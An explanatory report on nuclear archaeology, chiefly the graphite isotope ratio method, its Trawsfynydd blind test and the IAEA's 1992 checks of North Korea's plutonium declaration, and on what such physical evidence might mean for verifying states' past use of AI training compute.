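# Reconstructing past AI compute use from physical evidence: nuclear archaeology and its possible counterparts

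## What would it mean to verify past compute use?

Nuclear archaeology is the practice of estimating how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium a state has made from the physical traces that production leaves behind. These substances, called fissile materials, are the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons and by far the hardest part to make, so a state's past output limits how many bombs it could have built. Analysts can measure the traces in the graphite and steel of old reactors and in the waste uranium from enrichment plants long after production stops.

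Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and some researchers want governments to be able to agree limits on this use of computing power, or compute. A state that signed such an agreement would want to know how much compute its rival had already used, and on what. For more than thirty years, physicists have worked on the similar question of how much plutonium a state has produced, but nobody appears to have published a method for compute that starts from physical evidence alone.

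### The problem with declarations

The nuclear question became pressing at the end of the Cold War. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) addressed it after the United States and Russia had agreed to cut their combined arsenals from some 50,000 warheads to fewer than 10,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, requires non-nuclear states that accept its inspections to declare where their fissile material is and how much they have. But it is hard to know whether a declaration covers everything. A government might keep back enough material for a dozen bombs as a hedge, and fear of this might stop other governments from disarming.

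Inspectors would begin by asking for a full production history and the original operating logs, which record how much fuel went into the reactor, what power it ran at and how hot the coolant got. They could then compare these with records of uranium mining, purchases and electricity consumption. Fetter pointed out that a state can falsify all of these records. Inventing a consistent false history is hard, but people who know the plant intimately could do it. A state that had secretly extracted a little plutonium could write a log showing that the reactor was never refuelled. A state that had made weapons-grade uranium could claim to have made the amount of reactor-grade uranium that would have taken the same raw material and enrichment work. Inspectors get some help from old paper records, because laboratories can check the composition of the paper and ink, but very little from computer files.

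Visiting the plant does not settle the matter either. Inspectors can confirm how a reactor is built, but the same reactor could have been run in many different ways. Fetter wanted evidence of how the operators had actually run the plant, and he proposed two sources: long-lived radioactive atoms that build up in the permanent parts of a reactor core, and the mix of isotopes in enrichment waste. He expected most declarations to be honest, and meant physical evidence for cases where the records left doubts in place or increased them.

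Both of these difficulties carry over to AI and probably get worse. A data centre's records are computer files from the start. A hall full of AI chips is compatible with an even wider range of past activity than a reactor, because the same chips can do almost any kind of numerical work.

### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors call a declaration correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state declares ten kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find exactly ten, the declaration is correct. If the state has another five kilograms in a tunnel, the declaration is also incomplete, and weighing the first ten more carefully would not reveal that.

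Richard Hooper, a former director in the IAEA's safeguards department, explained in *The Changing Nature of Safeguards*, an IAEA (2003) article, that the agency's accounting methods gave reliable assurance about declared material but, until the early 1990s, had limited ability to check whether a declaration was complete. Inspectors assumed that a state's first report was complete. After a clandestine weapons programme was discovered in Iraq, the agency's board told it in 1991 to verify the completeness of South Africa's first report. In a later report to the board, the IAEA (2013) described checking both correctness and completeness as its right and obligation.

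Inspectors check correctness one plant at a time. To check completeness, Hooper wrote, the agency had to look at the state as a whole and ask whether its production, imports, equipment purchases and research made sense together. Checking completeness also requires more goodwill from the state, since inspectors may need access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide.

### Why a limit on the future depends on the past

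If two states agree to make no more plutonium, and one of them already has enough for fifty undeclared bombs, the agreement locks in its advantage. AI has a similar problem. Nobody can stockpile compute, because an hour of chip time is gone once it has passed, but the trained model remains as a file of numbers. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that whoever holds that file can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. If states capped the size of training runs next year, a state that had secretly trained a model this year would still have it.

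Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb, whereas AI models age quickly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. While the field moves fast, a hidden training run from three years ago might hardly matter. But an agreement strict enough to make anyone ask for a declaration of past compute use would presumably also slow new training, so an old hidden model would stay close to the state of the art for longer.

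### Four questions about past compute

Some units come first. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and is the usual unit for counting AI compute. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Chips never reach their peak arithmetic rate for long, since they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves. These quantities combine simply:

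total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of running time × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well on its data. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which can be done on the same chips as training.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verification of AI rules much as the IAEA divides its own task. A verifier has to check that the declared uses of compute are as claimed, and separately that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. For past activity it helps to split things further, into four questions:

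- How much compute did a state or company use in total over some period? The number of chips, their running time and their electricity consumption all bear on this, because they add up over every job the chips did.
- How large was the largest single training run? A total gives only an upper limit, since the chips may have spent the period on many small runs or on inference. Limits for each site are not enough either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each, in different places, could carry out one large run together.
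- What did the developer train? Shavit noted that a model for social benefit and a model for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Evidence about the hardware alone is therefore unlikely to answer this.
- Did undeclared sites exist? Perfect evidence from every declared data centre would leave this open. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through the supply chain than hope to detect secret data centres.

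In the nuclear case, the total matters most, because a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium is about equally useful to a bomb-maker whichever reactor it came from. Total compute is less informative, because one training run of 5×10^26 FLOP and five thousand runs of 10^23 FLOP add up to the same total but produce very different models. Policy tends to focus on the single run. Scher and Thiergart chose a limit on training compute as one of their test cases partly because the size of a run sometimes serves as a rough proxy for risk. Physical evidence can therefore most plausibly establish total compute, while a treaty would probably regulate the size of individual runs.

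### A reference run

A hypothetical training run of 5×10^26 FLOP might use 100,000 H100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it does about 3.96×10^14 useful operations per second, so the run needs about 1.26×10^12 chip-seconds, or 350 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, that takes roughly 3,500 hours, or 146 days. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kW of electricity, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the site draws 140 MW on average and the run consumes about 490 GWh.

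All of these inputs are assumptions, and utilisation would be the hardest for an outsider to determine. The table holds the others fixed, including the 1.4 kW, though in practice that would vary somewhat with the workload.

| | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation (reference run) | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 470 million | 350 million | 280 million |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 195 days | 146 days | 117 days |
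| Electricity | 660 GWh | 490 GWh | 390 GWh |

Working backwards through the table, from energy to compute, is less precise. Even an inspector who knew that a site had used exactly 490 GWh on a single run, but knew only this range for utilisation, could place the run anywhere between 3.75×10^26 and 6.25×10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster, together with its physical signature, among the open research problems. The estimate also depends on number format. The H100's peak rate is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, so an 8-bit run at the same utilisation would need about half the chip-hours for the same number of operations.

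The figure of 5×10^26 FLOP is a round number used for illustration and does not represent any particular model. The largest real runs may well have passed it by the end of 2026. Chip-hours and electricity scale in proportion to compute, so ten times the compute on the same chips takes ten times as much of each.

### Proposals for checking compute

Nearly all technical proposals for verifying AI compute depend on equipment installed beforehand. In Shavit's design, the clearest early example, firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data and intermediate checkpoints, and inspectors would check that the transcript could have produced the snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden supply. With these measures, inspectors could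 determine with high probability whether a chip owner had broken the rules "in the past few months". Shavit acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade those chips or even find them.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined the record of nuclear treaties. He found that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures, while the IAEA's earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The weapons programmes behind those facilities were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. Each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one, and he recommended that states build a limited system for AI early and extend it later. This is sensible advice for the future, but it implies that there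 will be little or no monitoring data for a period that has already begun.

Later proposals are similar. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. They judge that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research before anyone can use them, though physical inspections to count chips could start at once. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. None of these can recover a measurement that nobody took. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These can reveal much more about the past, because an engineer can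 describe last year's training run even if nobody was monitoring it. How well this works depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. Similar doubts led Fetter to look for physical evidence.

Two works from 2026 suggest that much remains to be done. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined whether 24 IAEA tools could be adapted for AI. She rated voluntary reporting by developers, which could include summaries of compute use, as moderately feasible. She gave detailed hardware inventories of data centres a low feasibility rating because they would require a central verification body with the power to demand them, and none exists. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) caution that the available mechanisms vary in maturity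 and that mutually acceptable arrangements will need further research and testing.

### What states have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, no reported agreement between states had required anyone to declare past compute. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was still not operating in mid-November. The supply chain accord commits ten countries to protect AI supply chains and to act together against theft and smuggling. It might one day make chips easier to count, but it covers the movement of technology, not what anyone has computed with it.

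Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same week. Their main result on AI, as the US Treasury secretary described it in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, was a commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on the technology but didn't say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. American companies have made promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the accord does not require them to report to regulators. They also expect binding, verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time. Any declaration of past compute that the two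 governments eventually agreed on would have to cover years of chip use that no jointly trusted device had recorded.

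## How does graphite reveal a reactor's lifetime plutonium production?

A production reactor makes plutonium by exposing uranium to neutrons. More than 99% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-238. (Isotopes of an element differ only in their number of neutrons, which barely affects their chemistry but can greatly change how they behave in a reactor.) When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days to plutonium-239. The neutrons come from the fission of a rarer isotope, uranium-235. Fetter roughly estimates that each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons, of which one causes another fission, about one makes plutonium, and 0.4 are absorbed by other materials. The reactor makes about a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat.

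Some of those other neutrons end up in the moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that uranium absorbs them more readily. The first production reactors used graphite for this. In the typical layout described in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004), up to 2,000 fuel channels, each about six metres long, run through a stack of graphite blocks and together hold between 50 and 200 tonnes of uranium. Operators replace the fuel often, but the graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life, so it absorbs neutrons from every load of fuel, including any the operators did not log.

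Fluence is the total number of neutrons that have passed through a unit area of material over its life. If the flow of neutrons is steady, the fluence is the flow per second multiplied by the time. The fluence in the graphite next to a fuel channel is proportional to the number of fissions that have taken place in the fuel, so an analyst who knows the fluence and the reactor's design can work out how much plutonium the fuel has made.

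Graphite reactors are common enough to make this method worth using. *A One-Group Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (Chesson, 2007) lists them in the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Japan and North Korea, whose Yongbyon reactor is of this type.

### From radioactive traces to isotope ratios

Fetter planned to work out the fluence from long-lived radioactive isotopes in the core. Their half-lives had to be at least 100 years, so that hardly any of the atoms would have decayed since the reactor started. The isotopes also had to be rare in nature, and slow neutrons had to produce them from natural isotopes. He ruled out gases, which might have escaped, and fission products, which might have leaked from the fuel. Of 67 isotopes with long enough half-lives, only ten met all the conditions.

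Carbon-14 was a poor choice, even though it was the most obvious of the ten. Neutrons make it from the carbon-13 in graphite but also from nitrogen, and eight parts per million of nitrogen yield as much carbon-14 as all the carbon-13 does. The amount of nitrogen in a reactor changes over the years, so nobody could say how much carbon-14 to expect. Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59, which neutrons make from traces of calcium and nickel.

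An analyst who measures calcium-41 still has to know how much calcium the graphite originally contained. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory that began working on the problem in 1993, found that impurities in graphite vary far too much to assume a starting amount. *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* (Reid, Morgan and colleagues, 1999) lists measurements for six grades of graphite from Hanford, the site of the main American plutonium reactors. Calcium ranged from 0.13 to 210 parts per million and boron from 0.04 to 3. Levels differed between manufacturers, between batches, and within single blocks.

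The PNNL group solved this with the graphite isotope ratio method (GIRM), which measures the ratio of two isotopes of the same element. Natural boron contains about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons extremely well and turns into lithium, while boron-11 hardly absorbs any, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as the fluence rises. A block with 3 parts per million of boron and one with 0.04 start with the same ratio and still have matching ratios after the same fluence. The analyst therefore needs enough boron to measure but doesn't need to know how much there was at the start.

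The starting isotope ratio is the same everywhere because it is fixed in nature and manufacturing does not normally change it. Reid and colleagues make an exception for very light elements such as lithium, whose isotopes can separate slightly during manufacture.

### The arithmetic of a burning isotope

How readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons depends on its cross-section, which one can think of as the size of the target it presents. Physicists write it as σ and measure it in barns, where one barn is 10^-24 square centimetres. Each small addition to the fluence, dΦ, destroys a fraction σ dΦ of the remaining atoms. If the other isotope in the pair stays constant, the ratio R falls exponentially from its starting value R0:

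R = R0 × exp(−σΦ)

An analyst measures R and solves for Φ. The accuracy of the result depends on the sensitivity factor, which is the percentage change in a measured trace for a one per cent change in the past activity that caused it. Here the factor is |d ln R / d ln Φ|, which equals σΦ for the formula above. The percentage error in the fluence is the percentage error in the measured ratio divided by this factor, so a factor of 0.5 doubles the error and a factor of 0.01 multiplies it by a hundred.

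Gesh uses a cross-section of about 2,830 barns for boron-10 in graphite at 420 kelvin (147°C). At a fluence of 2×10^20 neutrons per square centimetre, which is low for a production reactor, σΦ is 0.57 and the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls from 0.248 to 0.141. A 1% error in the ratio then causes an error of about 1.8% in the fluence, which is tolerable.

A large sensitivity factor is useful only if enough of the trace remains to measure. At 10^22 the formula gives a factor of 28, but the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 has fallen to about 10^-13. A cubic centimetre of graphite that began with one part per million of boron would have about 10,000 atoms of boron-10 left, among nearly 10^17 of boron-11. The boron-10 in a speck of ordinary boron from the laboratory would far outnumber them.

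For titanium, the formula greatly underestimates the change in the ratio of titanium-48 to titanium-49, because it leaves out the titanium-49 that forms when titanium-48 absorbs a neutron. Standard nuclear data give titanium-48 a cross-section of about 8 barns for neutrons at room temperature, or about 6 at the graphite temperature used for boron. By the formula, a fluence of 10^22 should destroy only 6% of the titanium-48, which suggests a sensitivity factor of 0.06. But natural titanium contains nearly 14 atoms of titanium-48 for each atom of titanium-49, so converting 1% of the titanium-48 adds almost 14% to the titanium-49. When the calculation includes this build-up and the slow loss of titanium-49 to further neutrons, the ratio roughly halves by 10^22. The table gives approximate values for one graphite temperature.

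| | Fluence 2×10^20 | Fluence 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Boron-10/boron-11 (starts at 0.248) | 0.141 | about 10^-13 |
| Sensitivity factor | 0.57 | 28 |
| Error in fluence from a 1% error in the ratio | 1.8% | ratio too small to measure |
| Titanium-48/titanium-49 (starts at 13.6) | 13.4 | 7.2 |
| Sensitivity factor | 0.017 | 0.48 |
| Error in fluence from a 1% error in the ratio | about 60% | about 2% |

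So boron suits reactors that ran at low power or only briefly, and titanium suits those that ran hard for years. Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, find that every isotope pair they studied works well only in a middle range. Errors are large before that range, when neutrons have created very little of the new isotope, and after it, when the ratio approaches its limit and stops changing. An analyst therefore needs to know roughly at what power the reactor ran and for how long before choosing an element, or else has to measure several.

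### Which isotope pairs are usable

Between them, these sources set out the conditions that a pair has to meet:

- The element must sit in a part that stayed in the core from the first day. PNNL ruled out control rods and coolant pipes because operators routinely replaced them.
- There must be enough of the element to measure accurately.
- The two isotopes must absorb neutrons at different rates, and the rates must suit the fluence.
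- The starting ratio must be known.
- The isotopes must be stable or very long-lived, so that the ratio does not drift after the reactor shuts down.
- Nothing else in the reactor should add to either isotope. Carbon fails here, because nitrogen turns into carbon when it absorbs neutrons and some reactors use carbon dioxide as a coolant.

Uranium is a particularly useful impurity. Reid and colleagues obtained six ratios from it, three between uranium isotopes and three between isotopes of the plutonium that forms when uranium-238 in the graphite absorbs neutrons. All six should give the same fluence, so if one disagrees with the rest, the analyst knows something is wrong. Someone trying to fool inspectors by planting foreign material in the core would have to get all six right.

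The condition about starting ratios has no counterpart in AI chips, because they have no electrical property that nature fixes at the same value in every new chip.

### From a graphite plug to a total

Inspectors begin by cutting graphite samples from the reactor. Engineers had already done this for decades to study how the graphite ages, and machines for the job were on sale. The machine travels down an empty fuel channel and cuts a plug about a centimetre wide and two centimetres long from the wall. Inspectors have to record each sample's exact position because the fluence varies across the core.

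The laboratory then has to clean the samples. A fuel element that failed years ago may have left uranium, plutonium and fission products on the channel wall, and traces of boron and lithium are almost everywhere. Gesh lists vacuuming, blasting with dry ice beads, and plasma etching as effective treatments.

Cleaning can easily fail to remove contamination from graphite, as PNNL found when it tested uranium as an indicator. Reid and colleagues took ten samples of unused Hanford graphite from storage and irradiated them in a research reactor at the University of Missouri, to fluences of up to about 1.6×10^20. One grade of graphite contained 3 to 10 parts per billion of natural uranium, which was enough to measure. But two of the three grades they examined already contained uranium that had been in a reactor, and the team traced this contamination to the building where the graphite had been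 stored. Machining the surfaces did not remove it, and the team had to exclude two of the ten irradiated samples from the analysis. The other eight agreed well with calculation.

Contamination complicates Gesh's claim that the method resists tampering because only neutrons can change the ratios. That reason holds for atoms that were in the graphite from the start, but a sample also contains whatever has got into it since. PNNL's own uranium readings went wrong without anyone trying to cheat. Measuring several elements helps, since an accident or a deception is unlikely to shift them all consistently.

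Once the sample is clean, the laboratory measures the ratios with mass spectrometers, instruments that sort atoms by mass and count them. For boron, PNNL fires a beam of ions at the sample's surface and analyses what comes off, which leaves the sample nearly intact. Titanium, uranium and plutonium need chemical separation first, which destroys the sample. In the Missouri test, chemists burned the graphite slowly in pure oxygen, dissolved the ash in acid, and collected the uranium and plutonium on a single bead of resin, a step that took three days.

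A model of the reactor then converts each isotope ratio into an amount of plutonium. The model covers one fuel channel and the graphite around it, and its inputs are the size and composition of the fuel, its metal cladding, the coolant and the moderator. A program calculates how neutrons of different energies spread through this region, and from that how the isotope ratio at the sampling point should change as plutonium builds up in the fuel beside it. The result is a curve relating the isotope ratio to grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel.

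Gesh gives an example from BEPO, an early British experimental reactor. Two laboratories measured the boron ratio, and a third set of measurements gave the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Comparing each result with the curve for its ratio showed that the fuel at the sampled spot had produced a total of about 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre. If production was the same along a whole six-metre channel, the channel would have made a little under 100 grams over the reactor's life.

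BEPO also shows that the physics model can limit the accuracy of a fluence estimate much more than the laboratory measurement does. In the most heavily irradiated part of the core, PNNL measured a boron ratio of 0.0261. The exponential formula converts this to a fluence of about 8×10^20, whereas the full computer model and an earlier British compilation of data both give about 10^21. The sensitivity factor is above 2 here, so only an enormous measurement error could explain the 20% gap. The gap probably arises because the formula treats all the neutrons as if they had a single, simple spread of energies.

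The last step is to estimate the whole core's plutonium production from a few dozen points. Inspectors cannot sample 2,000 channels at many depths, but a few dozen points are enough because neutrons travel a long way through graphite between collisions, so the fluence changes smoothly. It peaks at the centre and falls in roughly a cosine curve to about a quarter of that value at the edge. Analysts fit a smooth three-dimensional surface to the local results, giving more weight to the more certain ones, and use it to add up the plutonium across the core. Random errors in single samples largely cancel. Gesh demonstrates this with invented data containing random errors of up to 10%, and the fitted curve ends up within 1% of the true one.

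Analysts can fit a shape built from plain cosine functions, which assume little about how the reactor ran but need many samples, because there must be more samples than functions. Or they can take the shape from a detailed simulation of the whole core, which is very accurate if the operating history is right but may be badly wrong otherwise. Heasler, Burr and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium (Pu) produced*, combine the two, so that the cosine functions can correct the simulation where the samples disagree with it. This seems the right choice for verification, because inspectors are unsure about the operating history.

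### The blind test at Trawsfynydd

In 1994, PNNL first tried the method on irradiated graphite from a Hanford reactor and a French one. The full test came in 1995 and 1996 at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales that the British were decommissioning. Its Magnox reactors burned natural uranium and were cooled by carbon dioxide. The British supplied graphite from 90 known positions in one reactor, along with details of the core, the fuel and the fuel cycle, but withheld the total plutonium production. PNNL's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* confirms that the analysts made their estimate without knowing what the operator, Nuclear Electric, had declared.

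PNNL used only titanium because the reactor had run at fairly high power for years. The analysts converted each ratio into grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel, fitted cosine functions to the 90 results, and multiplied the average by the total length of fuel. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) reports that PNNL estimated 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, and that the operator's records of reprocessed fuel showed 3.633 tonnes.

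A gap of 3 kilograms in 3.6 tonnes is less than 0.1%, which overstates the method's accuracy. Wood and colleagues put the standard error for a well-characterised graphite reactor at "less than 2%", meaning that about two estimates in three should fall within 2% of the truth. For Trawsfynydd, 2% is about 73 kilograms. If 2% is the real standard error, an estimate would come within 3 kilograms only about one time in thirty, so PNNL was somewhat lucky. The operator's figure also has some uncertainty. The test is important because it showed that the method contained no large mistake, but one reactor is not enough to tell whether the usual error is 1% or 4%.

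The British also cooperated, supplying accurate information about the design and the fuel. The analysts did not know the correct answer in advance, but they had reliable inputs, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method would work against an operator who was trying to mislead them.

Even so, the result compares well with what Fetter expected. He thought laboratories could measure the radioactive atoms to within a few per cent, but that uncertainties about the reactor's design, its records and the computer model would limit the accuracy of the final estimate to about 10%. GIRM depends less on the records, because most of the useful ratios do not require a detailed power history. It still depends on the design and the model, which is why Wood and colleagues add the condition "well-characterized".

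Other published error estimates are higher than 2%. Gasner and Glaser cite ±3–7% for earlier work on graphite reactors. Wood and colleagues themselves use 2.55% when estimating what the method could achieve in Russia, and combine it with 2% for plutonium lost in reprocessing, which gives an error of about 3.2% for each reactor. The evidence seems to support an error of 2–3% for the amount produced in a well-documented graphite reactor, and larger errors where the documentation is poor.

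The Russian calculation covers thirteen reactors that together made about 145 tonnes of plutonium. Wood and colleagues assume that the errors for different reactors are independent and therefore partly cancel. This gives a standard error of about 1.5 tonnes, or 1%, for the total, compared with an uncertainty of 8 tonnes in the best estimate from historical information. But the same laboratory would analyse all the samples with the same nuclear data and similar models. If it made the same mistake for every reactor, the errors would add up to about 4.7 tonnes. The true uncertainty is presumably between 1.5 and 4.7 tonnes, which is still less than 8 tonnes.

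These estimates are far too imprecise to account for individual bombs. The IAEA estimates that about 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for one bomb, so an error of 73 kilograms at a single reactor corresponds to about nine bombs. GIRM could expose a state that had understated its production by a tenth, but not one that had withheld a few kilograms.

### Reactors without graphite

Several countries made plutonium in reactors moderated by heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water. Gasner and Glaser note that such reactors were prominent in the programmes of Israel, India and Pakistan. The water cannot serve as a record, but the core also contains the calandria, a metal vessel that holds the water and has tubes running through it for the fuel. The vessel is usually made of an aluminium alloy and lies close to the fuel. An old sample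 of reactor-grade aluminium that they had analysed contained plenty of titanium and boron to measure, at 200 and 2 parts per million respectively.

They tested the idea in computer simulations of NRX, a Canadian reactor. India obtained a copy of NRX and used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. The fluence in such a reactor can reach several times 10^22. Boron is useless at that level, and certain isotope ratios of chlorine, calcium, titanium and nickel are better indicators. Some of these ratios include chlorine-36 or calcium-41, two of the ten radioactive isotopes on Fetter's list, so his approach is still useful in the form of ratios.

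Gasner and Glaser also proposed taking several samples along a single fuel channel to find its average fluence, then using a simulation of the core to convert that average directly into the reactor's total production, instead of fitting one surface to the whole core. In their example, an average fluence of 4×10^22 in one ring of channels implies a lifetime production of 264 kilograms of plutonium. Sampling a second channel gives another estimate of the total to check against the first. This method takes fewer samples and would work even if inspectors could reach only part of the core. However, it relies more heavily on the simulation, which supplies the fluence in all the unsampled channels.

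Their results were calculations, and they called for a full-scale test. Wood and colleagues record a first practical demonstration for heavy-water reactors in 2012, using samples from the tubes in the core, but nothing on the scale of Trawsfynydd. The metal may also be newer than the reactor. If an operator replaces core parts after an accident like NRX's partial meltdown in 1952, the new parts contain evidence only of what happened afterwards.

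PNNL had earlier applied the method to research reactors. *Isotope Ratio Method Analysis of the Ford Nuclear Reactor* (Cliff, Frank and colleagues, 2005) presents its results with the University of Michigan from the university's Ford reactor, and PNNL went on to a Russian-designed reactor in Tbilisi. PNNL's *Determination of Light Water Reactor Fuel Burnup with the Isotope Ratio Method* (2007) describes measurements of titanium isotope ratios in the zirconium alloy parts that hold fuel together in ordinary power reactors. These parts leave the reactor along with the fuel, so they can show how heavily one batch of fuel was used but not what the reactor produced in its lifetime.

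In a reactor that is still running, inspectors could install monitor tags, small pieces of metal of known composition that are sealed into the core and removed years later. Experimenters have long measured fluence in a similar way, by putting small uranium wires next to their samples. The inspectors would choose the element to suit the expected fluence and would know its starting ratio exactly. But a tag, like a monitoring device on an AI chip, records only what happens after someone installs it.

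### Where the method runs out

GIRM requires cutting samples from the reactor's core, so the owner has to agree and the core has to be accessible. Wood and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the method on one of the old Hanford reactors, but they had only about a year before the government sealed it, after which the work would have cost much more. They also thought treaty partners might need to develop the method further together before accepting the risks of letting others take samples. By 2014, twenty years after the first tests, no government had formally used the method to verify a declaration.

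Inspectors can check the dimensions of the channels, but the estimate still depends on the model because the amount of plutonium also depends on how long each load of fuel stayed in the reactor. Some of the plutonium undergoes fission or absorbs more neutrons, so fuel irradiated for longer contains less of it for the same fluence. This effect was small in production reactors that made weapons material, because they discharged their fuel early. It matters more for a power reactor like the one at Trawsfynydd, where PNNL had fuel-cycle data from the operator. Chesson built a nuclear data set for Magnox-type reactors so that analysts could test how errors in inputs such as the uranium cross-sections and fuel composition affect the result.

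Operators' figures can also be quite inaccurate without intent to deceive. In the Missouri test, fluences measured with wires next to the graphite averaged 1.7 times what the reactor's staff had reported. The staff's figures were approximate, and the staff and the experimenters had used different cutoffs between slow and fast neutrons. The discrepancy did no harm in the experiment, but in an inspection it could easily look like cheating until someone found the cause.

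The method estimates a reactor's lifetime plutonium production but reveals very little about when the plutonium was made. A reactor that ran at high power for five years can leave nearly the same isotope ratios as one that ran at low power for twenty. Ratios involving plutonium-241 are a partial exception, because its half-life of 14.4 years makes them depend on when the reactor ran. Gesh suggests using them to check the declared operating history. Inspectors with repeated access to a working reactor could also take samples during successive shutdowns and compare the totals. For a reactor that closed long ago, they can usually determine only total production.

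The fluence also does not show what the operators did with the neutrons. They can replace some of the uranium in the core with lithium to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the yield of nuclear weapons. Fetter thought it virtually impossible to distinguish plutonium production from tritium production using the fluence, and expected the problem mainly in heavy-water reactors, which the United States had used for both. If a state declares how much plutonium and tritium its reactor made, inspectors can check that the two amounts together match the number of neutrons, but they cannot rule out that the reactor made more plutonium and less tritium than declared.

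Finally, the method applies to one reactor at a time, so it cannot reveal a reactor that the state never declared.

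## What happened when inspectors had to check real production histories?

The best-documented case of inspectors having to check a real declaration without graphite samples is North Korea in 1992. The IAEA took samples at a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium, and compared them with the government's account of the plant's past operations.

### North Korea's single campaign

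North Korea gave the IAEA its first report on 4 May 1992. Officials said that a plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in one campaign in the spring of 1990. They said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods from the small graphite reactor on the same site. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, calculates that this would have taken about 70 of the nearly 8,000 rods in the reactor's core.

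The inspectors collected some of the separated plutonium and some of the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. Newly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but the plutonium-241 in it slowly decays into americium-241. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the separation took place. It reaches about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. As with boron in graphite, the analyst doesn't need to know how much material there was, so the traces on a wipe are enough. A wipe that picked up both old and new plutonium would give a date in between, so the method works best if different spots preserve plutonium from different campaigns. According to Albright, the results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

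A second problem was that the plutonium and the waste contained different proportions of plutonium-240. That proportion rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so it should be the same in plutonium and waste from the same fuel. The samples also implied that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or run at higher power, than North Korea had declared. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) concluded that the plutonium, the waste and the declared history of the fuel were inconsistent with each other and with a single campaign.

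In response, North Korea said that waste from a small experiment in 1975, which used fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, had mixed with the newer waste. It also said that the IAEA had not allowed for how unevenly the reactor had irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought these claims could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not those in the glove boxes. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account.

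### Why the samples could not give an amount

The samples were good evidence that the declaration was false, but they were little help in estimating how much plutonium was missing, because a smear from a glove box looks much the same whether 100 grams or 10 kilograms passed through the box. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". The amount was at most a few tens of grams if the extra fuel came from the research reactor, but it could be several kilograms if the fuel came from the graphite reactor.

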